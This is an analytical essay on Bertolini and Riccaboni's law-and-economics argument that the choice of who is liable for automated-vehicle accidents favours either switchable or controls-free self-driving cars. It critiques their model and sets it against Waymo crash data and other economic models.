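# Bertolini and Riccaboni on how liability rules select the technology of automated driving

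## The paper's question and the liability rules it starts from

Civil liability law determines who must compensate the victim of an accident. European legal systems built their rules for road traffic around a human driver who causes a crash by driving carelessly, after which the driver or an insurer pays. Automated driving unsettles this arrangement because software and sensors take over some or all of the steering, braking and watching of the road, and a car may crash while nobody is driving it. Lawyers usually ask who should pay in that case. Bertolini and Riccaboni (2020), in *Grounding the case for a European approach*, also ask how the answer affects which cars people buy and manufacturers build.

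Bertolini and Riccaboni argue that present rules delay automated driving by leaving too much of the cost of accidents with early buyers of automated cars. They would prefer a rule that names one party in advance to pay the victim of every accident, whether or not that party did anything wrong. But the choice of party affects which kind of car is favoured, because an owner who must always pay will want to keep the steering wheel, while a manufacturer in the same position will want to remove it. The authors call this the technology-selection effect of liability rules. Countries that named different parties would end up favouring different cars, so the authors want the European Union to make a single choice for all its members.

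Bertolini and Riccaboni distinguish liability from two other legal obstacles. Some countries must first change their definition of a vehicle. The authors read Italy's traffic code as covering only machines that a person drives, which keeps driverless cars off Italian roads. Countries also need rules for testing prototypes, though the authors think differences between these rules do little harm and may benefit the country that moves first. They consider liability more important because it also affects design.

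Bertolini and Riccaboni assume, but do not prove, that automated cars will reduce accidents. They concede that the data of the time could not support this statistically. The assumption matters because a rule that slows the spread of these cars leads to more deaths only if the cars are in fact safer.

The paper combines law and economics. Andrea Bertolini's staff profile at the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna lists him as an associate professor of private law in Pisa who directs a centre on the regulation of robotics and AI. His University of Pisa profile also lists a master's degree from Yale Law School and membership of RoboLaw, a research group on the law of robotics. He had already written on robots as products (2013), insurance for robotic devices (2016) and, for the European Parliament, artificial intelligence and civil liability (2020). Massimo Riccaboni is an economist at the IMT School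 for Advanced Studies in Lucca.

The *European Journal of Law and Economics* accepted Bertolini and Riccaboni's article on 16 October 2020 and published it online on 20 November, though later writers often date it 2021. The two share responsibility for nearly all of it, including the economic model and the conclusions about national laws. Bertolini alone wrote the section introducing the comparison of those laws and the sections on German and British law.

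### Two kinds of automation

Bertolini and Riccaboni's argument depends on their own distinction between two types of automation. In Type-1 automation, the user can switch self-driving on or off. In Type-2 automation, the car always drives itself and the occupant has no controls.

Bertolini and Riccaboni accept that Type-1 may be an early stage on the way to Type-2, but they insist that it may also be a final product. Some buyers like driving and want automation only as an extra feature, for use in a traffic jam but not on a mountain road, and even a perfect self-driving system would not change that. Type-1 therefore fits private car ownership much as it exists today. A car without controls offers only transport, which makes it easier to replace ownership with a service that sends a car on request. Bertolini and Riccaboni expect the two paths to have different effects on traffic, the use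 of urban space and the car industry, so they treat the choice between them as a matter for public policy.

The distinction cuts across the better-known levels of SAE International, an association of engineers. Chatzipanagiotis and Leloudas, in *Automated Vehicles and Third-Party Liability*, set these out:

| SAE level | What the system does | What remains for the human |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No sustained driving | All of the driving |
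| 1 | Either steers or controls speed | The rest of the driving |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and supervises |
| 3 | Drives, in the conditions for which engineers designed it | Stays ready to take over on request |
| 4 | Drives and handles its own failures, in those conditions | Nothing, while in those conditions |
| 5 | Drives and handles its own failures, without such limits | Nothing |

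The SAE levels measure how much of the driving a system can do and under what conditions, while the distinction between Type-1 and Type-2 depends on whether a person may choose to drive instead. A Level 5 car can thus be of either type, as Bertolini and Riccaboni say. They also say that a car without any human involvement is realistic only at Level 5, and they describe Level 4 cars as needing a driver's intervention or supervision. But under the SAE definitions a Level 4 system needs neither while it stays within its conditions, so a taxi without a steering wheel that serves a single city would be Type-2 at Level 4. Type-2 automation can therefore arrive earlier than they suppose in places where the conditions suit it.

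### One collision and the people who may have to pay

Suppose Clara lends her car to Marco, who switches on its self-driving function. The software fails to recognise a delivery van stopped ahead, and the car runs into it. The van's driver, Paolo, breaks a leg. Under European law as it stood in 2020, Paolo could seek compensation from up to three parties.

Marco is the obvious person for Paolo to sue. Most European countries make a driver liable for fault, which means failing to act as the law expects of a reasonable person, such as by breaking the traffic code or driving carelessly. Paolo must also show that this conduct caused the injury. But Marco was not steering, so any fault of his would lie in switching on the function in the rain or ignoring a warning to take over. A court would have to decide what a reasonable person does in a situation that few people have yet been in. Article 2054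 of the Italian Civil Code makes the claim easier, because the driver must pay unless he proves that he did everything he could to prevent the harm. When two vehicles collide, however, Italian law also presumes that both drivers were equally at fault until one of them proves otherwise, so Paolo has something to prove too.

Although Clara was at home, Italian law makes her liable as the car's owner unless she can show that the car was on the road against her will. Her liability is strict, so Paolo need not prove any fault. It is also joint and several with Marco's, so Paolo may demand the whole sum from either of them. The law holds owners liable because a driver may have no money, while an owner is easy to identify, probably has some means and can take out insurance. Bertolini and Riccaboni see this rule as an early instance of their own risk-management approach, but admit that it does little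 for safety. It gives Clara a reason to think about whom she lends the car to, but it may make Marco less careful, since someone else will pay.

France protects victims more strongly. Under the Loi Badinter of 1985, the victim has a claim once a motor vehicle is involved in the accident, and neither the driver nor the *gardien* (the keeper of the vehicle) can escape liability by pleading force majeure, an overwhelming outside event. Spanish law holds the owner liable in fewer cases, for example when the owner is the driver's parent. These differences matter later in the paper because Bertolini and Riccaboni treat owner and user as one person to simplify the analysis, and their worry about the early buyer is strongest in countries where ownership alone is enough for liability.

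The remaining party who could be liable is the manufacturer, under the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (1985), known as the Product Liability Directive. Directive (EU) 2024/2853 will replace it, according to EUR-Lex's *Defective products*. Article 1 of the 1985 directive makes a producer liable for damage caused by a defect in its product, and "producer" includes makers of components, importers, and firms that put their own name on the goods. Under Article 4, Paolo must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. He does not have to prove that anyone at the factory was careless.

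Liability then depends on whether the product was defective. Under Article 6 a product is defective when it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect, considering how the producer presented it, what uses one could reasonably expect, and when it went into circulation. A better model that comes out later does not by itself make the old one defective. Lawyers usually distinguish manufacturing defects, where one specimen departs from the producer's own design, from design defects, where the whole series shares the flaw, and from defects in the information that users receive. If a badly soldered sensor caused the crash, Paolo's expert can compare it with a good one. If every car of the model would have failed to detect the van, he has a harder task. Bertolini and Riccaboni say he must show that a safer alternative design was feasible and that the producer should have adopted it. The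 directive does not state this test explicitly, and they draw here on American writing about product liability. Their two examples of manufacturers who had to pay are also American cases: Toyota for unintended acceleration and Ford for the fuel tank of the Pinto. Still, it is hard to see how a court could decide what safety the public may expect from driving software without hearing experts on what other software can do.

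Even if a defect is proven, the producer can escape liability through the development-risk defence in Article 7(e). To do so, it must prove that scientific and technical knowledge, when the product went into circulation, did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Suppose that the software missed the van because of an unusual reflection from wet paint, and that nobody could have known of this effect when the car left the factory. The manufacturer then owes Paolo nothing under the directive, unless the country has used its right under Article 15 to exclude the defence. Bertolini and Riccaboni say that the defence brings product liability close to a judgment of fault, with the burden of proof on the producer. That is a fair description of its effect, but they also describe the defence as proof that the design matched the state of the art, which is looser than the text. A producer who knew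 of the flaw but had no better design available could not rely on Article 7(e), because the defect was discoverable.

The directive covers the injury to Paolo's leg but not the damage to his delivery van, because it compensates property damage only for things in private use. It also does not cover Clara's own car, because it excludes damage to the defective product itself. Marco's carelessness, however, would not reduce what the manufacturer owes Paolo.

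In practice Paolo will probably not claim directly against any of these people. The Motor Insurance Directive of 2009 obliges member states to ensure that vehicles carry insurance against liability to others, so the insurer of Clara's car pays. The authors think this works well for ordinary cars, because the rules are clear, the liable parties are easy to find, and insurers have plenty of statistics to set premiums. The insurer, or Clara if she has paid, may then seek the money from the manufacturer, a right lawyers call recourse. That claim falls under the Product Liability Directive, so whoever brings it must prove a defect and overcome the manufacturer's defences. For a minor crash, the technical evidence may cost more than the claim is worth.

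Bertolini and Riccaboni see the small number of successful cases against producers since 1985 as a reason to doubt that the directive works. That evidence is weaker than they suggest, because few defects or many private settlements would produce the same small number. They observe more persuasively that driver's fault and product defect seldom arose in the same case before automated driving, since either the person had driven badly or the brakes had failed. Chatzipanagiotis and Leloudas likewise describe a system in which liability rests with the driver and only exceptionally with the manufacturer. In the crash with the van, both questions arise together, and each defendant has an interest in blaming the other. Some manufacturers had already offered to avoid this dispute by accepting liability themselves. Volvo's chief executive said in 2015 that the company would do so for its cars in autonomous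 mode, but such a promise binds only the firm that makes it.

### Calabresi and the cost of accidents

Bertolini and Riccaboni judge such rules by drawing on Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar whose book *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) helped to found the economic analysis of law. Calabresi asked what society should do about accidents as a whole, whereas earlier lawyers had mostly asked whether a particular injurer should compensate a particular victim. He took it as axiomatic that accident law serves mainly to reduce "the sum of the costs of accidents and the costs of avoiding accidents" (quoted in Posner 2005, *Guido Calabresi's The Costs of Accidents*).

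The sum includes the cost of avoiding accidents because safety also costs money. If a car has a one in 10,000 chance each year of a crash that does €500,000 of harm, the expected loss is €50 a year. A sensor that removes the risk is worth having at €30 a year but not at €80. Calabresi calls these the primary costs. Secondary costs depend on how losses are spread, since a loss that would ruin one person is small when 100,000 policyholders share it. Tertiary costs are those of running the system, such as courts, experts and insurers' offices. Coleman (2005), in *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents*, explains why spreading losses is partly a matter of fairness. If preventing an accident would have cost more than the harm it did, efficiency gives no reason to charge the injurer, and the victim bears the loss from a policy that benefits everyone. The development-risk defence raises the same difficulty.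 Charging a manufacturer for a flaw that nobody could have discovered may not improve the design, but somebody must bear the loss, and it seems unfair to leave it with Paolo.

To reduce primary costs, Calabresi advises finding the "cheapest cost avoider", the party who can reduce the cost of accidents at the lowest cost, and making that party liable. In the crash with the van, this could be the manufacturer, who can improve the software for every car at once, or Marco, if leaving the function off in heavy rain takes him only a little effort. In a car without controls, Marco is no longer a candidate, and the manufacturer is much more likely to be the cheapest cost avoider.

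Both commentators raise objections that matter when applying these ideas to cars. Posner complains that Calabresi called liability for fault "absurd" without studying how it works, and cites later research showing that such liability reduces accidents, including car accidents, partly through insurance premiums. He adds that no-fault compensation for injuries at work, which Calabresi credited with a large gain in safety, may have made workers less careful. He also finds the idea of secondary costs confused, since compensation only transfers money from one party to another. Coleman once worked within Calabresi's framework but later rejected its starting point. He came to believe that a person who injures another through lack of due care has wronged that person and owes repair for that reason, which a scheme that merely allocates costs leaves out.

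Bertolini and Riccaboni do not address these objections, and their use of Calabresi is selective. They cite him in support of placing liability on the party best able to identify, reduce and insure a risk. But they also want liability rules to serve compensation first, and leave safety mainly to product regulation and manufacturers' concern for their reputation. Calabresi put reducing accidents first. The two aims can justify holding different parties liable. Marco may have been able to prevent the crash at the lowest cost, while the manufacturer is better able to insure against it.

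## How present rules burden the early buyer of an automated car

Bertolini and Riccaboni use a model of a crash between two vehicles to make their case about early buyers. They call an automated car an A-type vehicle and a traditional car an N-type, and for simplicity they leave out pedestrians, cyclists and pile-ups. One part of the model determines which vehicle is responsible. If it is the automated one, another part gives the share of the cost that its owner cannot pass on.

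### The worse-performing vehicle pays

Bertolini and Riccaboni divide the spread of automated driving into three stages. In S0, the situation in 2020, almost every vehicle is N-type, and the question after a crash is which driver was at fault. Si is a long period in which N-type and A-type vehicles share the road, because people keep their cars for years and governments are unlikely to ban the old ones. In Sf, the final stage, nearly every vehicle is A-type. Recordings from the cars should then make it easier to find out what happened, but with no driver to blame, the dispute becomes a product liability claim. Most of the model concerns Si, since the choices buyers make during it determine whether and how soon Sf arrives.

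At every stage, liability falls on the vehicle that performs worse. Performance covers driving ability, prudence and respect for the traffic code, and Bertolini and Riccaboni measure it against perfect driving, D. A human driver achieves a fraction α of D, between 0 and 1. The average human driver achieves ᾱ, and an automated vehicle achieves β.

In mixed traffic, an automated car's performance also depends on its surroundings, so Bertolini and Riccaboni multiply β by two more fractions. γ stands for the quality of the infrastructure, such as data connections and sensors in the road, and n for the effect of the share of automated cars in traffic. They assume that automated cars can coordinate with one another but have trouble predicting what people will do. A human driver may guess that the car ahead is about to turn without signalling, while the software either fails to anticipate the turn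 or slows down unnecessarily.

The automated car's performance is therefore βnγD, against ᾱD for the average human. It performs worse, and its side must pay, when βnγ is less than ᾱ. Dividing by nγ gives the condition

β < ᾱ/(nγ).

Suppose ᾱ is 0.6, n is 0.8 and γ is 0.9. The threshold is 0.6/(0.8 × 0.9), or about 0.83, so a car with a skill of 0.7 would be liable even though the average human has a skill of only 0.6. If the average human's skill is 0.8, the threshold rises to about 1.11, which no car can reach because β cannot exceed 1. Until traffic or infrastructure improves, even a perfect automated car would be liable in every crash with an average driver.

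Bertolini and Riccaboni then adapt the model to Type-1 cars, which a person drives for a fraction t of the time. Performance becomes a weighted average of the person's driving and the machine's: tα + (1 − t)βnγ, again multiplied by D. If the owner is an average driver, t cancels out and the threshold stays the same. They justify this assumption by saying that owners who drive better than average and those who drive worse cancel each other out. That may be true across all drivers, but early buyers are unlikely to be representative. Bertolini and Riccaboni note that bad drivers may switch first because they gain most from automation.

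### How much of the cost stays with the owner

Once the automated car is the responsible vehicle, the authors divide its responsibility into three shares. RP is the share due to the producer, RI the share due to whoever manages the infrastructure, and RU the share that belongs to the user in any case. RU includes harm for which the producer has a defence, such as a defect that nobody could have discovered. In a Type-1 car it also includes the user's own mistakes. The owner's expected burden is

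E(RP + RI) + RU,

where E is the fraction of other parties' shares that the owner fails to recover from them.

The model counts Clara and Marco as one person. Suppose the crash with Paolo's van causes €100,000 of harm, and that RP is 0.7, RI is 0.1 and RU is 0.2.

| E | Owner's share of the cost | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 × 0.8 + 0.2 = 0.2 | €20,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.2 = 0.6 | €60,000 |
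| 1 | 1 × 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0 | €100,000 |

If the courts worked perfectly, the owner would pay only for what the law assigns to her. If recourse against the manufacturer and the infrastructure manager always failed, she would pay for everything, including harm caused by software she could not inspect.

### The cost of proving a defect

Bertolini and Riccaboni expect E to stay high, mainly because proving a defect under the 1985 directive costs so much. Suppose Paolo's claim was only €8,000 and Clara wants to recover it from the manufacturer. She must prove the defect and show that Marco was using the car in a normal or at least foreseeable way. If the expert analysis costs €15,000, she will drop the claim even if she is right. The manufacturer then avoids the cost of its defect, as it does after every similar small crash.

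A Type-1 car adds disputes about who should have been in control. If the manufacturer blames Marco, he can answer that the car should have refused to drive itself in the rain, or that its warning came too late for a person whose attention had naturally drifted. Bertolini and Riccaboni cite research on how easily drivers' minds wander. They think either side could win such an argument, and that this uncertainty encourages litigation and makes it hard for insurers to know which party needs cover for which risk.

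Black boxes, which record what a car was doing before a crash, could show that the self-driving function was on and when the warning sounded. Bertolini and Riccaboni welcome them but say that knowing the driving mode is not enough to judge whether Marco's decision was reasonable or whether the software was defective. To interpret the data, an expert may need code that the manufacturer does not want to release.

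Bertolini and Riccaboni are also sceptical about reversing the burden of proof so that the manufacturer must show its product was not defective. They object that this would require proving a negative and would change the whole basis of product liability law. The reversal might also achieve little, because the manufacturer understands the data best and could select whatever supports its case, leaving the owner to find the flaw in that account.

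These are good reasons to think that neither measure would reduce E to zero. But Bertolini and Riccaboni concede that a reversed burden of proof would help victims and owners, and in their formula even a partial reduction in E helps. With the shares used above, lowering E from 0.9 to 0.4 would reduce the owner's share of the cost from 92% to 52%. They also write mostly as if the individual owner had to sue. An insurer with hundreds of claims about the same model could pay once for an analysis of its software, and they mention such economies of scale later, when they discuss making the owner liable.

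### What is wrong with the equations

Some of the mistakes in the published model are easy to correct. Bertolini and Riccaboni describe E as the efficiency of the legal system but set it at 0 for a perfectly efficient system, so it measures inefficiency. They define n as a decreasing function of the share of automated cars, but their argument requires it to increase, since they say automated cars perform better as they become more common. They also give the condition for buying an automated car as β < ᾱ/(nγ), which is the condition for being liable. The inequality should point the other way.

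The formulas for the three shares have a deeper problem. For Type-1 cars, the authors define the infrastructure manager's share as

RI = (1 − t)nβl(γ − 1),

where l is the fraction of responsibility that the law assigns to parties other than the user. Since γ is at most 1, RI is never positive. With t = 0.5, n = 0.8, β = 0.7, γ = 0.9, l = 0.75 and a human skill of 0.6, RI comes to −0.021, while RP is 0.21 and RU is 0.363. The authors state that the shares add up to 1, but these add up to 0.552, which is exactly the car's performance as a fraction of D. The formulas have divided up how well the car drives instead of who is to blame when it crashes. As a result, a better car carries more responsibility, and a flawless one on flawless infrastructure carries the most. The calculation of the owner's burden is still usable, but only if one ignores these definitions and simply treats RP, RI and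 RU as shares of the cost, as in the table above.

Bertolini and Riccaboni also claim, without deriving it, that in a perfectly efficient legal system the technology would give buyers no reason to prefer either kind of car once β equals ᾱ. This does not fit the rest of their model. If β and ᾱ are both 0.6 and nγ is 0.72, the automated car performs at 0.43 in real traffic and the human at 0.6. A buyer who avoids that car is avoiding a worse driver, and it is hard to blame liability law for her choice. There may still be a reason to encourage her to buy it, because each additional automated car is supposed to improve the performance of the others, and she is not paid for that benefit. But this is as much an argument for a subsidy as for a new liability rule.

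The model also leaves out what the buyer would pay if she chose an ordinary car. An average driver who collides with other average drivers should be liable about half the time. With the shares used above, the owner of an automated car pays less than half the cost of her crashes whenever E is below 0.375, even if her car is always the responsible one. She would then pay less than she would with an ordinary car, assuming the two cars crash equally often. If the automated car crashed less than half as often, she would pay less even with E at 1. The equations omit the number of crashes, the size of losses, the price of the cars and insurance premiums, and it is hard to say anything about a decision to buy a car without them.

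These omissions matter most for the paper's conclusion that, without reform, buying an automated car makes sense only when it outperforms the average human "by many folds". The performance scale ends at 1, so a perfect car is only 1.67 times as good as a human who scores 0.6, and a threefold advantage is possible only if the average human scores a third or less. In the first example above, the car needed to be about 1.39 times as good. Bertolini and Riccaboni may have had accident rates in mind, which would make the phrase more sensible. A human at 0.8 falls short of perfection by 0.2 and a car at 0.95 by only 0.05, which could mean a quarter as many accidents. But the paper does not specify how performance translates into accidents, so its model does not support the conclusion on that reading either.

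The verbal argument does not depend on the equations. Where national law makes an owner strictly liable and recovering the money is expensive, she or her insurer will bear some costs that the manufacturer caused. That remains plausible and is a reasonable complaint about the law. It is less clear that this noticeably delays automated driving, because Clara pays a premium rather than the damages themselves, and an insurer that expects few crashes can charge her little even if it never recovers anything from the manufacturer.

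### Driverless cars in ordinary traffic

Bertolini and Riccaboni say that while automated cars are few, a human driver may still be better at anticipating other people's mistakes. They had little data on this in 2020. Since then, Waymo, an American company that runs driverless taxis, has put enough cars into ordinary city traffic to test the claim.

The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) covers 56.7 million driverless miles through January 2025. It compares Waymo's cars with human drivers in the same places, on the same types of road and in the same types of vehicle. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes involving injuries, serious injuries or airbag deployment. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, where one might expect reading other drivers to matter most, were 96% less frequent. None of the eleven crash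 types was significantly more common. Waymo supplied the mileage and bases its safety reporting on this research.

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), researchers at the American Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reached a similar result by a different method in *Rise of the machines*. Companies must report even light scrapes to the federal government, while ordinary drivers often report nothing. The researchers therefore read the companies' descriptions of crashes from 2021 to 2024 and kept those that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported to the police. They compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same urban areas, leaving out motorways.

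| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All police-reportable crashes | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |
| Crashes with injuries | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% lower |
| Running into the car ahead | 0.04 | 0.43 | 91% lower |
| Being hit from behind | 0.26 | 0.43 | 40% lower |

In this sample, people drove more than 4,000 miles for every mile that Waymo drove. n should therefore have been at its lowest, yet the automated cars crashed much less often. If crash rates are a fair measure of performance, βnγ was already above ᾱ. Automated cars might do even better when more of the cars around them are automated, so n may still rise with their number, but the data contradict the suggestion that they must become common before they can outperform people.

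The advantage varied from city to city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 3% higher in Austin, where the figure is based on just two crashes. The injury figures also overstate the cars' advantage somewhat, because about half of the Waymo vehicles in these crashes had nobody inside to be hurt. Waymo now reports 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

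Insurance claims come closer than crash rates to showing who had to pay. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a paper on setting premiums for automated cars, describes a study of claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Property damage claims were 88% lower than for the driving population as a whole, and bodily injury claims were 92% lower. Compared with newer cars that have modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%. An insurer with such figures has little reason to charge more to insure an automated car than an ordinary one, even if it recovers nothing from the manufacturer.

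All this evidence comes from one company, Waymo, whose taxis leave no driving to the passenger. Teoh and colleagues could not calculate rates for its competitors, which publish little or no mileage data. The buyer in the model privately owns a Type-1 car and may switch on the system in the wrong conditions or fail to take over. Waymo's record shows that automated cars can do well in human traffic, but it provides no evidence about the buyer's mistakes or her chances of recovering money from a manufacturer.

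### Cautious cars and impatient drivers

Bertolini and Riccaboni give buyers another reason to hesitate, related more to time than to liability. They use the hawk-dove game, a standard model of conflict in which two players choose at the same time whether to be aggressive or yield. Two doves share the prize, a hawk takes all of it from a dove, and two hawks fight and reduce what the winner gets. At a junction, the prize is going first. Manufacturers will probably program their cars to yield, both for safety and because the public reacts strongly to accidents caused by machines. Once human drivers learn this, their best response is to push ahead, even if that means breaking the traffic code. An ordinary car then becomes more attractive to buy because it gets its owner home sooner.

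Bertolini and Riccaboni describe this game but leave it out of their equations, where caution has the opposite effect. They treat prudence as part of performance, so a car that yields should be liable less often. A driver who breaks the traffic code in front of an automated car also risks having its sensors record the offence. And if the cautious car's real disadvantage is a slower journey, changing who pays for accidents would not remove it.

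Crash reports show only part of how such encounters go. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used reports from all American operators for 2021 to 2024 to compare the types of crash that driverless and human-driven cars have. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars ran into another vehicle about once for every eight times another vehicle ran into them, while the ratio for human drivers is one to one. Because operators write these reports themselves, Jang based the ratio on the recorded points of contact rather than the written accounts. Driverless cars were standing still in 20% of their collisions with vehicles crossing their path, compared with 0.4% for human-driven cars.

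This is consistent with a car that stops and waits while others keep moving, but it does not show that other drivers recognised the car as driverless and took advantage of it. If they often did so dangerously, or if the cars' caution regularly surprised other drivers, driverless cars would probably be hit from behind more often than ordinary ones. Teoh and colleagues found a rate 40% lower, although their sample was too small to rule out no difference. Drivers may be pushing in front of these cars without hitting them, which would delay the passengers but would not appear in crash data.

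## How the choice of liable party favours one kind of automation

Bertolini and Riccaboni want to spare Paolo and Clara the inquiry into who caused the crash. Under their risk-management approach, the law names in advance the party best placed to identify and reduce a risk and to manage its cost, usually through insurance. That party has few or no defences. Paolo then has a one-stop shop, where he claims from the named party and any recourse against others comes afterwards.

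The 1999 European directive on consumer sales worked in a similar way. Someone who bought a faulty washing machine could take it back to the shop, although the shop had not built it. The shop had to repair it, replace it or refund the buyer, and could then seek compensation from its supplier.

A one-stop shop would end the dispute among Marco, Clara and the manufacturer, because one named party pays for the accidents its vehicle is responsible for. Somebody must still decide whether the car or the van was responsible for the collision. The approach also leaves open who the named party should be. A manufacturer can do more to reduce the risk, while an owner is easy to find and already buys insurance. Bertolini and Riccaboni think either choice would reduce litigation, but they care which one the law makes because it affects design.

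### Compensation or prevention

Bertolini and Riccaboni, unlike Calabresi, do not rely on liability mainly to improve safety, and they cite two American works in support. In one of them, *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argue that lawsuits over widely sold products are expensive and add little safety, because regulators and customers already put pressure on manufacturers. But in summarising this argument in *Car accidents in the age of robots* (2021), De Chiara, Elizalde and colleagues point out that product liability may be useful where market forces and regulation are weak. Both could well be weak for a new kind of car, which most people are buying for the first time and regulators are still learning to test.

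The other work, by Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok (2012), studies an American statute of 1994, which Bertolini and Riccaboni date to 1992, that ended manufacturers' liability for small private aircraft once the aircraft were 18 years old. Helland and Tabarrok found that accidents became less likely after an aircraft passed that age, apparently because pilots and owners took more care when they could no longer sue the manufacturer. The finding is better evidence that people take less care when a manufacturer will pay, but only weak evidence that reputation keeps manufacturers careful, since they had designed these aircraft long before their liability ended. That people take less care in this situation is a problem for any plan to make manufacturers liable for cars that people can still drive.

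Li, Faure and Havu (2022), in *Liability Rules for AI-Related Harm*, defend liability as a way to prevent harm. They expect AI systems to depend on people for the foreseeable future, so the law should give each person or firm involved a reason to reduce the cost of accidents. A one-stop shop can do this only through recourse. If the manufacturer pays Paolo and then sues Marco for ignoring a warning, Marco has a reason to be careful, but the suit revives the dispute that the one-stop shop was meant to avoid.

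Bertolini and Riccaboni's doubts about deterrence are also hard to reconcile with their main claim. If liability can lead a manufacturer to remove the steering wheel, it can presumably also lead it to fit a better sensor. Their complaint that claims under the 1985 directive rarely succeed would not apply to the much stricter rule they propose.

### If the owner always pays

Suppose the law makes Clara liable for every accident her car causes, no matter who or what was driving. Her insurer sets the premium according to how safe the car is, how often she drives it herself and how well she has driven in the past. The insurer keeps its right of recourse against the manufacturer.

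Bertolini and Riccaboni expect an owner in this position to want a say in how the car is driven. She may let the machine drive to keep her premium low, or pay more for the pleasure of driving. She would want to be able to switch between the two, so the rule favours Type-1 automation. They do not expect the rule to speed up the spread of automated cars, because the owner would bear as much as she does today when recourse fails completely. The only gain would be fewer lawsuits and more certainty.

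Owner liability may not favour Type-1 at all. Clara wants to drive because she enjoys it, and liability only changes what driving costs her. While the software drives worse than she does, she has a good reason to keep the controls. Once it drives better, driving by hand raises her premium, so the rule gives her a reason to do without them. The prediction also assumes that the owner and the user are the same person. A taxi company does not want passengers to drive its cars, and owner liability would give it more reason to remove the controls.

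### If the manufacturer always pays

Now suppose the manufacturer pays for every such accident, even when the car had no defect and Marco made the mistake. It can use its contracts and business relations to recover money from the firms that supply data or internet connections, which should be easier than suing them. It can also insure a whole fleet at once and add the cost to the price of the car. The share of this cost that buyers bear depends on how readily they would buy something else.

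A manufacturer that must pay for Marco's mistakes has a reason to prevent them. Bertolini and Riccaboni therefore expect it to remove the controls, or to limit their use to situations where safety requires a human. They conclude that the rule favours Type-2 automation and brings automated cars to market sooner.

Bertolini and Riccaboni recognise that Marco might drive carelessly if he never had to pay. They answer that he could still face administrative and criminal penalties, and that recorders in the car could show how he drives. The manufacturer could then adjust what it charges him, either when it sells the car or over time if he pays by use. Careless driving is not a problem in a car that has no driving controls.

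But this answer weakens the selection effect. If a manufacturer can charge Marco the full cost of the risk he creates by driving, it has no reason to remove the steering wheel. The better the recorders work, the less it gains by removing the controls.

### When it matters who pays first

Ronald Coase's *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) showed that the initial legal rule may not affect the outcome if people can bargain freely and at no cost. Here prices and insurance premiums could take the place of bargaining. Suppose Clara travels 10,000 kilometres a year, and the expected harm to others is one cent per kilometre when the car drives itself and four cents when she drives. A car without controls then causes €100 of expected harm a year, while a car with controls causes €250 if she drives half the distance herself. Driving is worth €200 a year to her.

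| Who pays the victim | What Clara is charged for | Extra yearly cost of having controls | Clara's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Her own driving | €150 | Keep them |
| Manufacturer | Her own driving | €150 | Keep them |
| Manufacturer | The same amount as every other buyer | €300 | Give them up |

In the last row, the manufacturer includes the cost of accidents in the car's purchase price. Driving by hand then costs Clara and other buyers nothing extra, so they do more of it. If the manufacturer expects them to drive the whole distance themselves, it must recover €400 a year on a car with controls and only €100 on one without. Clara would have paid an extra €150 a year for the risk she meant to create, but she will not pay the €300 difference.

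The selection effect therefore depends on manufacturers being worse than motor insurers at charging people for the way they drive. This is plausible when a firm sells a car once and never deals with the buyer again, while an insurer can raise the premium every year. A similar effect would arise if the law barred manufacturers from recovering money from careless users, or if buyers looked closely at the price of a car but hardly at the premiums that follow. These conditions are less likely to hold for a car that sends data to its manufacturer and runs on a monthly subscription.

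### What economic models predict

Bertolini and Riccaboni do not extend their model to the two proposed rules. Other economists have worked out how manufacturers and drivers would respond to different liability rules, but mostly for choices other than the one between Type-1 and Type-2.

De Chiara and colleagues compare ordinary cars with fully autonomous ones. A single manufacturer of autonomous cars may invest in better technology and then sets a price. Drivers, who differ in how burdensome they find careful driving, decide which car to buy. Whoever controls the driving then chooses how much care to take, which for the manufacturer means keeping the software safe and up to date.

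A driver who buys the autonomous car saves the effort of driving carefully. Under strict liability, she also avoids the damages she would otherwise owe for accidents. Under a negligence rule, which requires fault, a careful driver owes no damages, so the autonomous car is worth less to her. Suppose her effort costs €300 and the expected damages are €200, while the manufacturer spends €220 on care and expects to pay €100 in damages.

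| Rule for drivers | Rule for the manufacturer | Most she will pay | Manufacturer's cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Strict liability | €500 | €320 | €180 |
| Negligence | Negligence | €300 | €220 | €80 |
| Negligence | Strict liability | €300 | €320 | −€20 |
| Strict liability | Negligence | €500 | €220 | €280 |

In the third row the automated car does not sell, even though the total cost of care and accidents is €320 with it and €500 without it. A country would be in roughly this position if it made manufacturers pay for every accident with an automated car but held ordinary drivers liable only for fault, as most of Europe does. Bertolini and Riccaboni's claim that manufacturer liability speeds adoption therefore depends on how the law treats people who keep their old cars, which they do not discuss.

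De Chiara and colleagues recommend strict liability for both sides while the technology is developing, because the manufacturer then gains from every accident its research prevents. They add that people who never pay for accidents will use autonomous cars too much, so they would have the user pay the state after an accident, in addition to what the manufacturer pays the victim. This payment would apply even to a passenger in a Type-2 car, who cannot drive carelessly but can still take too many trips.

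Dawid and Muehlheusser (2020), in *Smart Products*, are more pessimistic about strict liability. They follow a manufacturer over time and fit their model to the American car market. Strict liability makes autonomous vehicles safer in the long run, but it reduces early investment in safety and slows their spread. Liability based on negligence encourages early investment without harming long-term safety.

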